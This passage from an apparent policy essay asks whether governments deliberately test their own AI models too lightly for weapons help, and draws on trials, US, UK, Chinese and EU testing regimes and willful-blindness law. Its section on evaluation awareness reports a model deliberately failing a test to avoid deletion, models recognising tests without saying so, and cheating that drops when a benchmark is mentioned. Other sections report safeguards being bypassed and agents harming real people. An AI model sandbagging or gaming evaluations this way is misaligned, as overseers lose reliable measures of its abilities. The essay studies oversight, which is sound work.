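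Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This is a weak negative finding because so few people in either group succeeded. When planning the trial, the researchers had expected success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

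But the group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and more than a doubling of the chance of success.

Hong and colleagues published all of these results. A government that preferred not to know could have published only the comparison of 5.2 and 6.6 per cent, and its report would still have been true. An outsider should therefore look for results on partial progress and for the size of effect the test could have detected. A high pass mark is not suspicious in itself, since experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated how many participants would succeed.

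Using beginners also limited what the trial could find. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for help with their experiments. More experienced users might have done better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

A thorough programme would also test experts, but a government might have left them out for honest reasons. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, as one of the trial's researchers notes in a post published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). Success is also harder to define for original research than for an established procedure.

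### How quickly does a negative finding go out of date?

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, says the result gave some confidence that AI had no large effect as of mid-2025. That was a fair conclusion about the models tested. Four new leading models came out during the trial, according to METR, and the full results appeared only in February 2026.

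In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND re-examined why the participants had failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes one task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 participants with AI as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, so a lack of practical skill appeared to be a major obstacle.

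The participants' notebooks showed that many of those 56 had asked for several pieces, some of them wrong, and had then used the wrong ones. The AI models had often given bad advice about which pieces to choose. Only 29 people had a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 out of 29) instead of 21 per cent.

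Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The older models also coped much worse with badly written prompts. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, although better advice on a computer may not lead to success in a laboratory, and some people who chose the wrong pieces would have failed later anyway. Even though the 2025 trial was careful, a government that cited it today would be offering little evidence about current models.

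A government can weaken a test by running it on an early version of a model, or by waiting until an open model is already public. Outsiders can compare the date and version in the report with the model that people are using, but a mismatch may only mean that good studies are slow. METR says companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks to run. It proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. That compromise works only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after release, so it doesn't work for open models.

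Lack of money is a less convincing excuse for a rich country, since the whole trial cost $1.9 million. The trial also took four people more than a year, and METR considers skilled staff scarcer than funding. A newly founded government testing institute may honestly be unable to find enough skilled staff, but years of low salaries or vacant posts would weaken that excuse.

### What if the model knows that it is being tested?

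Even a well-funded tester who wants accurate results may underestimate what a model can do, because AI models increasingly recognise tests and some may then hold back. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test and found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test.

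That experiment gave the model an unusual reason to fail. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (CMS, 2026), published in January, reports that Britain's institute had found that models could underperform when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did so unprompted. But models now commonly recognise tests. O'Brien reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Testers who wait for a model to say that it has recognised a test will therefore miss most cases. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

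The effect on results is harder to measure. Anthropic's investigators found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of their audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the company gave little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

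Two experiments from November suggest that a model's beliefs about the purpose of a test affect its results. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found that merely telling a model about the evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or a false one shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions. In a small and tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7 per cent of attempts instead of 34 per cent, possibly because the sentence hinted at what the testers were looking for.

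Both experiments concern a model's behaviour, which it can change more easily than its knowledge of biology. They make it harder to be sure that a model that gives little help in a test would give equally little to a real attacker, though they do not show that models are hiding weapons uplift. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties overseers rely on are weakening.

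Testing also has a theoretical limit. A person with normal colour vision can pretend to be colour-blind by ignoring what she sees, but a colour-blind person cannot fake normal vision, because she will give the same answer for cards that the examiner can tell apart. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a general version of this for AI models. Testers who look only at a model's answers cannot detect a perfect imitation of a weaker model, however many questions they ask. Real models may not be able to imitate that well. Still, officials who argue from such tests alone that a model lacks an ability are assuming that it cooperated.

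Honest testers would report how often the model appeared to recognise the test and what they did about it. A government that wanted to find little might leave this out, or use an obviously artificial test. But many honest testers would also have little to report, because they cannot inspect a company model's internals.

### Which signs point to deliberate thinness?

Weak elicitation, old results and untested domains can all come from a lack of staff, money or access. The strongest evidence that they are deliberate comes from comparing what a state does in one case with what it has shown it can do in another.

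Suppose a government's experts spend months on a rival country's model, remove its refusals and publish a long report on its dangers, but give their own national champion's model only a short questionnaire. The government cannot say that it lacks the skill to test more thoroughly. It might say that the foreign model was open and easy to download, while the domestic one sits on a company's computers. The fairest comparison is therefore between foreign and domestic open models, which testers can obtain equally easily. If the government tests those differently too, access can't explain the difference.

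Narrowing the tests after a warning is also suspicious. For example, a pilot study might show beginners making surprising progress with a model in one domain, and the next year's programme might drop that domain or raise the pass mark. Bova and colleagues warn that testers may dismiss early signs of danger as false alarms and design new tests to justify the dismissal. Some warnings are false alarms, and then testers should correct the method. A general budget cut could also shrink the programme, but it would be unlikely to affect only the domain that had produced the warning.

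A change to a pass mark is easier to trust if the people making it do not know whom it will help. Hong and colleagues changed a pass mark after their trial had finished, but they made it easier to meet, recorded the change, and made it before learning which participants had used AI. Officials who raise a pass mark after seeing the results cannot defend the change in the same way.

Finally, a government may order its testers to stop. In August 2026, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and publicly gave its reason, which was that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people. It said it would make three changes before resuming, including tighter control of internet access. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had made the changes by 1 October and could resume most of its testing.

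An order to stop testing would look very different from a pause for a real security problem if it came from a trade ministry just before a result was due, with no reason and no conditions for restarting. The ministry could still invent a security problem, but the testers would know whether it was real and what they had been about to find out.

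## Are governments testing their own models lightly today?

The United States probably has more to lose from a bad result than any other country, because it hosts most of the companies with the best models. Since there is no treaty today, any reluctance to test must come from ordinary commercial and political motives.

### The American testing centre goes quiet

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 the department announced agreements that let the centre test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The terms were suited to producing accurate results. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, the centre would work in classified settings and study versions with reduced or no safeguards.

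The department later deleted the details from its website and gave no reason. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* notes that the deletion does not mean the testing stopped. Some federal officials had questioned whether the government should have access to unreleased models, because foreign spies might try to steal them. That worry could lead a government to talk less about its tests or run fewer of them.

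On 2 June Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They take part voluntarily, and the order creates no licensing requirement.

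The order names no biological, chemical or nuclear tests. A model could give substantial help with a pathogen and never become a covered frontier model, because only its hacking ability counts. The timing suggests an innocent explanation, because officials had been worrying since April about Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. The order also doesn't stop the government from running other tests. The May agreements covered national-security risks in general, and the centre's partnership with Scale AI produced its chemistry benchmark four months after the order.

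A week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. The centre was expected to keep testing internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, so the pause may be partly due to a dispute over who should do that work.

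OpenAI had called for a stronger centre only a week earlier. A national champion may want its government to test its models properly, because a good result from a respected tester can reassure customers and a large company can afford testing more easily than a small rival can.

### Too little money to look?

The centre has also had no permanent director since July, when Chris Fall resigned after three months in the job. His predecessor, Collin Burns, lasted four days. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, raised both departures in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published on 13 August. Khanna wrote that many people blamed Burns's removal on the administration's hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. If they are right, the government rejected a qualified tester because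 of an old job, and so put some other aim ahead of good testing.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). The novice laboratory trial in the previous section cost $1.9 million, so the American centre's entire budget would pay for about five such trials a year, with almost nothing left for staff or other tests.

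The centre's $10 million allocation is the best evidence that the United States is choosing not to test its models thoroughly, because a country with trillion-dollar AI companies could easily spend more. The NSA and other agencies also run tests, but they pay for them from their own budgets and the amounts are secret. The low figure could therefore mean that Washington tests little, or that it has moved the work to intelligence agencies.

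Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both predictions are plausible, and a larger budget would be early evidence for the second.

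### The secret framework

The administration said it had finished the voluntary testing framework by its 1 August deadline. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the framework is for testing hacking capabilities, which matches the order.

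By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish its AI review framework. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, large developers had already read it, while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. If the government also leaves open models out of the tests, it will fail to test the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

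The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House's cyber office then declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November.

The usual reasons for keeping test questions secret apply much less to the list of weapons the tests cover, or to what happens when a model does badly. The White House has withheld both as well, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone in the new programme is testing models' ability to help with a pathogen.

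### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Three days after the report about the centre's silence, the same administration forced Anthropic, one of America's most valuable AI companies, to take two models off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round the safeguards and told the company.

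*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department then used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

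The controls lasted until the end of June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to give the authorities future models to test before release. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not clear what had persuaded officials to lift them.

A government that only wanted to avoid bad news about its industry would not have done this. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, yet officials accepted serious damage to it within about a day of hearing from Jassy. In the worked example's terms, they accepted a large part of C, the cost of acting on a finding, though no treaty required them to.

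However, they acted on an outside discovery after the government had itself taken part in testing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute among those who tested Fable's safeguards before launch. Together, the testers spent thousands of hours and found no method that broadly defeated the safeguards. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company told the government the release date several times and nobody objected.

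The government's tests may not have missed anything important. Anthropic said that Amazon's technique had exposed a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders would ask. If she is right, the government acted on weak evidence of danger, which is the opposite of strategic ignorance.

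Anthropic was also out of favour. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the export controls as further punishment. In a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, denied that the controls were connected to the earlier disputes. Security was a separate concern. The NSA had reportedly been pressing for export controls before Fable came out, after Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 more organisations than the government had approved.

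An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level. Anthropic replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had shown. Anyone could settle that dispute by trying the same technique on both models. A government that tried it only on the company it disliked would be enforcing the rules against one champion while staying ignorant about another. The withdrawal is therefore good evidence that Washington will act against an American company, but weak evidence of how it would treat one it favours.

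It may also have made other companies more cautious about what they report. Amazon told the government about a flaw, and a product it had helped finance disappeared the next day. An Amazon engineer said colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". An executive who finds a similar flaw in a partner's model, or in her own company's, now knows that reporting it could lead to the loss of the product.

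### Did the silence cover Chinese models too?

If officials stopped CAISI from publishing in order to protect American companies, they had no reason to hold back its reports on Chinese models, which had usually made American models look better. In November 2025, for example, CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, but less capable than the leading American ones. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised CAISI's work on Chinese models in a letter asking the White House to let it resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

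On 23 July, six weeks after the reported instruction, the American and British testers still published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 was Moonshot's newest model, and the company planned to let anyone download it within days. The testers had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, which used 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code. The best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

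The findings also cover American models, which were tested with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. Without those safeguards, the American models were much better at attacking computer networks than the Chinese model that had worried Congress, and the US government published the figures. The government had plainly examined its own companies' models, at least for help with cyberattacks.

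The assessment criticises K3 by name because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but gives the main American results as averages across several models, which is more lenient towards the American models. There was a fair reason for the difference, since the testers had disabled safeguards that the public versions of the American models have. The assessment covers only cyberattacks, and the two governments published no finding about biological weapons with it, though such a finding would have been at least as urgent with an open release days away.

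One joint report does not show that the pause had ended. Britain's institute publishes regularly and might have released the results on its own. In his letter three weeks later, Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had told the centre in its AI plan to study these subjects and publish evaluations where appropriate.

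Such findings would have embarrassed Chinese companies and helped American ones, so a wish to protect national champions cannot explain why the findings stayed private. A general preference for secrecy or the loss of two directors in four months explains it better. Officials may also have wanted to avoid irritating Beijing while the two countries were setting up a dialogue on AI. The fact that these findings also stayed private weakens the inference that the centre went quiet because American models had done badly.

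### A test that the president did not order

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, ran its own test in spring 2026. It chose the four most widely used chatbots in the United States, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios. In one, an investigator posed as someone planning to kill many people with a homemade bomb, and in the other, as someone planning to attack the electricity grid.

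All four chatbots produced usable plans, each in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). The two bomb plans included specific buildings, dates and times. Every chatbot refused, removed material or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a city bomb squad.

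The GAO did not measure uplift. It had no comparison group working with only a search engine, and it ran the experiment once with each chatbot. Homemade bombs and rifle fire at substations would also fall outside a ban on help with weapons of mass destruction and major cyberattacks. The result is strong evidence that ordinary users could defeat the safeguards of the time, but it reveals little about how much harm those safeguards had been preventing.

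The report became public on 18 November. The GAO named the four chatbots but did not say which one produced which plan, and it removed details that might help an attacker, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The companies said they had strengthened their safeguards since the spring.

Maggie Hassan, a senator from the opposition party, had asked for the study. She gains if the public learns about a danger the administration has neglected, while a minister may lose. In a country with an independent legislature, officials who prefer ignorance have to consider that an auditor may look anyway. China's national audit office is a weaker check because it reports to the government whose departments it audits.

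### Britain mostly tests other countries' models

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests the institute has run since November 2023 in several fields relevant to national security. The institute's budget is about $80 million a year, if it is eight times the American centre's $10 million. AISI publishes results for named models. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of its hardest set of hacking tasks and Mythos solved 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Today, a Korean news site. AISI has also published cyber results for two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

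AISI was equally open about the misbehaving agents that made it pause its riskiest cyber tests in August.

This is the most open record of any government's testing, but Britain risks little by being open. Most of the models the institute examines belong to American or Chinese companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its profits go to an American parent. Britain's record shows what a rich country can do when it wants to know, which makes the small American budget harder to excuse. But it doesn't show how Britain would behave if a British company made the leading model and a bad result might ruin that company.

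The institute also relies on developers' goodwill, because no British law obliges them to hand over a model before release. A company that disliked a harsh report could be slower to share its next model, which gives even a neutral tester some reason to be lenient.

### What does China require?

China makes companies test their chatbots before releasing them to the public, but these tests mainly cover speech. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must assess the security of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion and register its algorithm with the authorities. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, most of them forbidden content such as threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable.

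A chatbot can pass such a test by refusing to answer, so the result is weak evidence of what the model could do if it didn't refuse. A state that can demand 2,000 questions about political and social content could also demand a serious test of how much a model can help with pathogens. It had not done so by the end of 2025, which shows that it considered political and social content more urgent, but not necessarily that it feared what a pathogen test would find.

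The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has state support, published tests of Chinese and foreign models for several severe risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons. It used a scale with green, yellow and red zones and found no model in the red zone. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and it called for deeper study. The laboratory would have had little reason to publish that doubt if it wanted only to reassure people. However, it also develops its own models, and it cannot order a company to hold back a release.

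China's security services may run much better tests in secret. They have the same reasons as their American counterparts to find out what terrorists could do with a domestic model, and they publish less.

### When Europe tried to protect its champions

European governments have left the clearest public record of putting AI companies ahead of binding oversight. In November 2023, as the European Union neared agreement on its AI Act, its parliament wanted legal duties for foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed this and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first.

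France had Mistral AI, which was only a few months old, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Both companies were tiny compared with their American rivals. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, who argued publicly against strict rules. After negotiators reached a deal in December, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. The hope of having a national champion can evidently be enough for a government to start protecting an industry that is still small.

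The three governments' paper would still have had developers publish "model cards" describing what each model could do and where its limits lay. The governments objected to the duties and penalties that might follow, not to learning what the models could do. They wanted a positive finding to have milder consequences, which could even make governments more willing to test, because a government has less to fear from a test if it need not punish its national champion. But without penalties, a company could also get away with publishing a thin model card.

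They got only part of what they wanted. The final law places binding duties on developers of the most powerful models, and every member state approved it in February 2024. Weeks later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard the company argue for the independence of European AI. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The European Commission kept to its timetable for general-purpose models, and Mistral agreed that month to sign the accompanying code of practice.

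Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to test them, including with deliberate attacks, and to reduce any systemic risks they find. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The code of practice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks among the risks that companies must assess. The duty to test applies whether or not a developer has already found a risk, which rules out the simplest form of strategic ignorance, not testing at all.

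The developer still does most of the testing and has a stake in the results. The Commission can run its own evaluations, but its enforcement powers under the Act began in August 2026, so it has had only a few months to use them. Most of the companies under this duty are American, and Europe loses less than Washington would by being strict with them. The Commission will find it harder to be strict when it has reason to doubt a report from Mistral, which is French.

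### Not looking or not telling?

The American evidence on cyberattacks shows much more secrecy than ignorance. The government tested American models with their safeguards off, published average scores that showed how capable they were, and gave the NSA a continuing role in measuring them. It withheld the testing framework, the details of its agreements with companies and most of the centre's reports. This most resembles the thorough secret test in the worked example. The government broke no promise by withholding this material, because no treaty required it to report.

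For biological and chemical weapons, the evidence is thinner and less reassuring. The May agreements could cover them, and the chemistry benchmark shows that the centre had not dropped the subject. But the order addresses only cyber capabilities, and the budget would barely pay for a few serious laboratory trials. These facts are equally consistent with a government that is avoiding an answer and one that was frightened by Mythos and is dealing with the most visible danger first. The second explanation is more likely for 2026, because officials had an obvious reason to hurry on cyberattacks, but it will become less plausible if the gap is still there in two or three years.

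The public record doesn't show how hard the classified testers tried, what they found about weapons other than cyberattacks, or whether any result delayed a release. A government that had tested every American model for help with pathogens and classified the results would look the same to outsiders as one that had tested none. The US government could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing which weapons it tests for, which model versions it tests, and when, without releasing any questions or scores.

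## When does the law treat avoided knowledge as knowledge?

If a company released a dangerous model, its government might tell the other parties to the hypothetical treaty that it never knew the model was dangerous. Criminal courts have dealt with this kind of excuse for more than a century and do not always accept it. Under the doctrine of *willful blindness*, if someone suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it, a court treats them as if they knew it. International law has no settled version of the doctrine, but international judges have decided what a state knew, and what it should have known, in cases about sea mines and genocide.

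### A car from Tijuana and a copied deep fryer

In the 1970s a stranger in a Tijuana bar offered a man named Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the boot and the back seat. Jewell testified that he did not know about the drugs. But there was evidence that he knew about the compartment, had good reason to guess what was in it, and chose not to look so that he could deny responsibility later. The judge told the jurors that they could convict Jewell even if he did not know about the drugs, as long as he had deliberately avoided finding out, and they convicted him.

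In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. The majority considered deliberate ignorance and knowledge equally blameworthy. It added that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are not quite certain of, so someone aware of a high probability that a car contains drugs can count as knowing that it does.

In his dissent, Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, imagined a child whose mother gives him a wrapped present in Mexico, and who decides to carry it home without finding out what it is. The child has deliberately avoided the truth, but he is innocent because he has no reason to suspect drugs. Kennedy argued that the judge should have told the jury to convict Jewell only if he was aware of a high probability that he was carrying drugs, and to acquit him if he actually believed he wasn't.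 Both requirements now appear in the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, which also protects defendants who were merely careless or foolish.

The Supreme Court set out its own test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case available on FindLaw. The French company SEB had patented a deep fryer that stays cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a reassuring letter.

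SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe the patent, which the court said requires knowledge. It held that willful blindness is enough if the defendant meets two conditions:

1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

A lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test as too broad, although it found enough evidence against Pentalpha under the stricter one. A person is not willfully blind if they merely know of a serious and unjustified risk, which is recklessness, or if they should have known of it but did not, which is negligence.

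Pentalpha's patent search was much like thin testing. The lawyer truthfully reported that he had found no patent that the fryer infringed, but Pentalpha had not told him the fact most likely to lead him to one. A government would do much the same if it heard of trouble with the version of a model that never refuses and then asked its testers to examine only the public version. The court treated this withholding as especially strong evidence against Pentalpha. A thin test could therefore harm a government's defence more than no test, if outsiders learned why officials had designed it that way.

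Many governments would still not count as willfully blind, because they would not have believed that uplift was highly probable. In the worked example, the government put the chance of uplift at 30 per cent. That risk is serious enough to make skipping the test reckless, but few judges would call it a high probability. A government could also keep its suspicions low by never asking its experts for an early opinion.

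American courts have applied the doctrine beyond drug cases to cases of foreign bribery, environmental crime and unpaid child support. Simons (2022) expects it to spread further now that the Supreme Court has endorsed it.

### Is deliberate ignorance as bad as knowledge?

Legal philosophers have found the Jewell majority's claim that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge too simple. *Contrived Ignorance* (Luban, 1999) describes criminal defence lawyers who rarely ask their clients, "Did you do it?" They ask what evidence the police might have, and cut off a client who seems too eager to confess. Officials could similarly ask a testing institute which reports are due but avoid asking what its scientists have seen.

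Luban argues that blame depends partly on what a person would have done with the knowledge. A "fox" would have gone ahead anyway and uses her ignorance as a defense, so she is at least as bad as someone who knows. An "ostrich" avoids the facts because she might stop if she knew them, and she may deserve less blame.

The worked example mostly assumes that the government is an ostrich, meaning that it would have reported a positive finding and restricted the model. A fox would have buried the finding. By Luban's reasoning, an ostrich deserves less blame, but its ignorance does more damage, because a test would have led it to make the model safer. A treaty that aims to prevent attacks therefore has at least as much reason to penalise ostriches as foxes.

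Douglas Husak and Craig Callender argued in 1994 that people are willfully ignorant only if they stay ignorant in order to keep an excuse. They also doubted that such people are always as blameworthy as those who know. Even when they are, in Husak and Callender's view, a court that convicts them under a statute requiring knowledge is stretching the statute. Kennedy objected on similar grounds in *Jewell* and again in *Global-Tech*, where he was the only dissenter. The *Jewell* majority replied that "knowingly" had long covered awareness of a high probability. That reply is weaker for treaties, which lack such a long line of cases, but drafters could meet the objection by writing willful blindness into the text.

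A legal standard based on motive would protect a government that skipped testing a model because it had no staff. It would also be hard to apply, because one cabinet minister may fear the result, another may want to save money and a third may not have read the briefing papers.

Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) objects that some people have good reasons to stay ignorant. Defence lawyers and doctors can be justified in not finding out whether a client or patient is telling the truth. Hellman proposes that chosen ignorance is blameworthy only when the choice is unjustified. This test works better for governments, because outsiders can assess a stated reason more easily than a private motive. On that view, the danger to real people justified AISI's pause in its riskiest cyber tests, but concern for a company's share price would not have.

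Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, gives the example of a chief executive who suspects his company is cheating on emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on finishing the new headquarters and never to mention the matter again. Sarch attributes two faults to people like this executive. They take a risk they know about, and they fail in a duty to inform themselves. Sarch thinks the two faults together can be as bad as knowing if the failure to inform oneself is serious enough, but that not every case of willful ignorance reaches that level.

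This account is probably the most useful for a weapons-assistance ban, because a state that has promised to test its models already has a duty to inform itself. It also explains why cancelling a cheap test of a worrying model is worse than skipping an expensive test of a model that raises little concern.

The doctrine becomes more important as more laws require proof of knowledge. In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, Sarch discusses bills in Congress that would have made some form of knowledge the default requirement for federal crimes, and notes that the doctrine would have offered a partial way around that requirement. A treaty that required knowledge would depend on the doctrine in the same way.

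### When one state helps another

The nearest general rule for states is Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of independent legal experts. Under Article 16, a state that helps another state commit an unlawful act is itself responsible if it knew the circumstances and if the act would also have been unlawful for it. Such help could include letting a neighbour's bombers refuel on their way to an illegal attack.

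*Aiding and Assisting* (Moynihan, 2016), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, examines how much the helping state must know. Actual or near-certain knowledge is enough, but *constructive knowledge*, meaning what a state should have known whether or not it did, is not. During the drafting, the Netherlands unsuccessfully proposed adding the words "should have known".

Willful blindness lies between the two. Moynihan defines it as a deliberate effort to avoid knowledge of illegality despite credible evidence, and concludes that it satisfies Article 16. A state cannot escape responsibility by refusing to read court judgments or reports from independent monitors on the ground.

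Moynihan does not think that willful blindness gives states a duty to make enquiries. That duty would belong to a rule about what a state should have known, whereas willful blindness concerns what it deliberately avoided knowing. A state that never had grounds for suspicion can therefore stay ignorant, but one that ignored credible warnings may count as having known. She accepts that this distinction is hard to draw in practice, because judges have to infer what a government knew and may be reluctant to believe it was ignorant when so much information is public.

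Article 16 would rarely apply directly to a government that left an AI model untested. It covers a state's help to another state, whereas a chatbot may help a lone extremist, and that help comes from a company. International law does not normally attribute a private company's conduct to the state unless the state directs or controls it. On the traditional view, failing to act does not count as help either. Moynihan also thinks the helping state must in some sense intend to assist the wrong, and a ministry that wants to protect its software industry does not intend an epidemic. Her argument applies here only by analogy, as a careful account of how a judge could treat a state's avoidance as knowledge.

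### Mines in the Corfu Channel

In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Britain argued that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, but Albania said it had known nothing. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known about the mines, although the judges never determined who had laid them.

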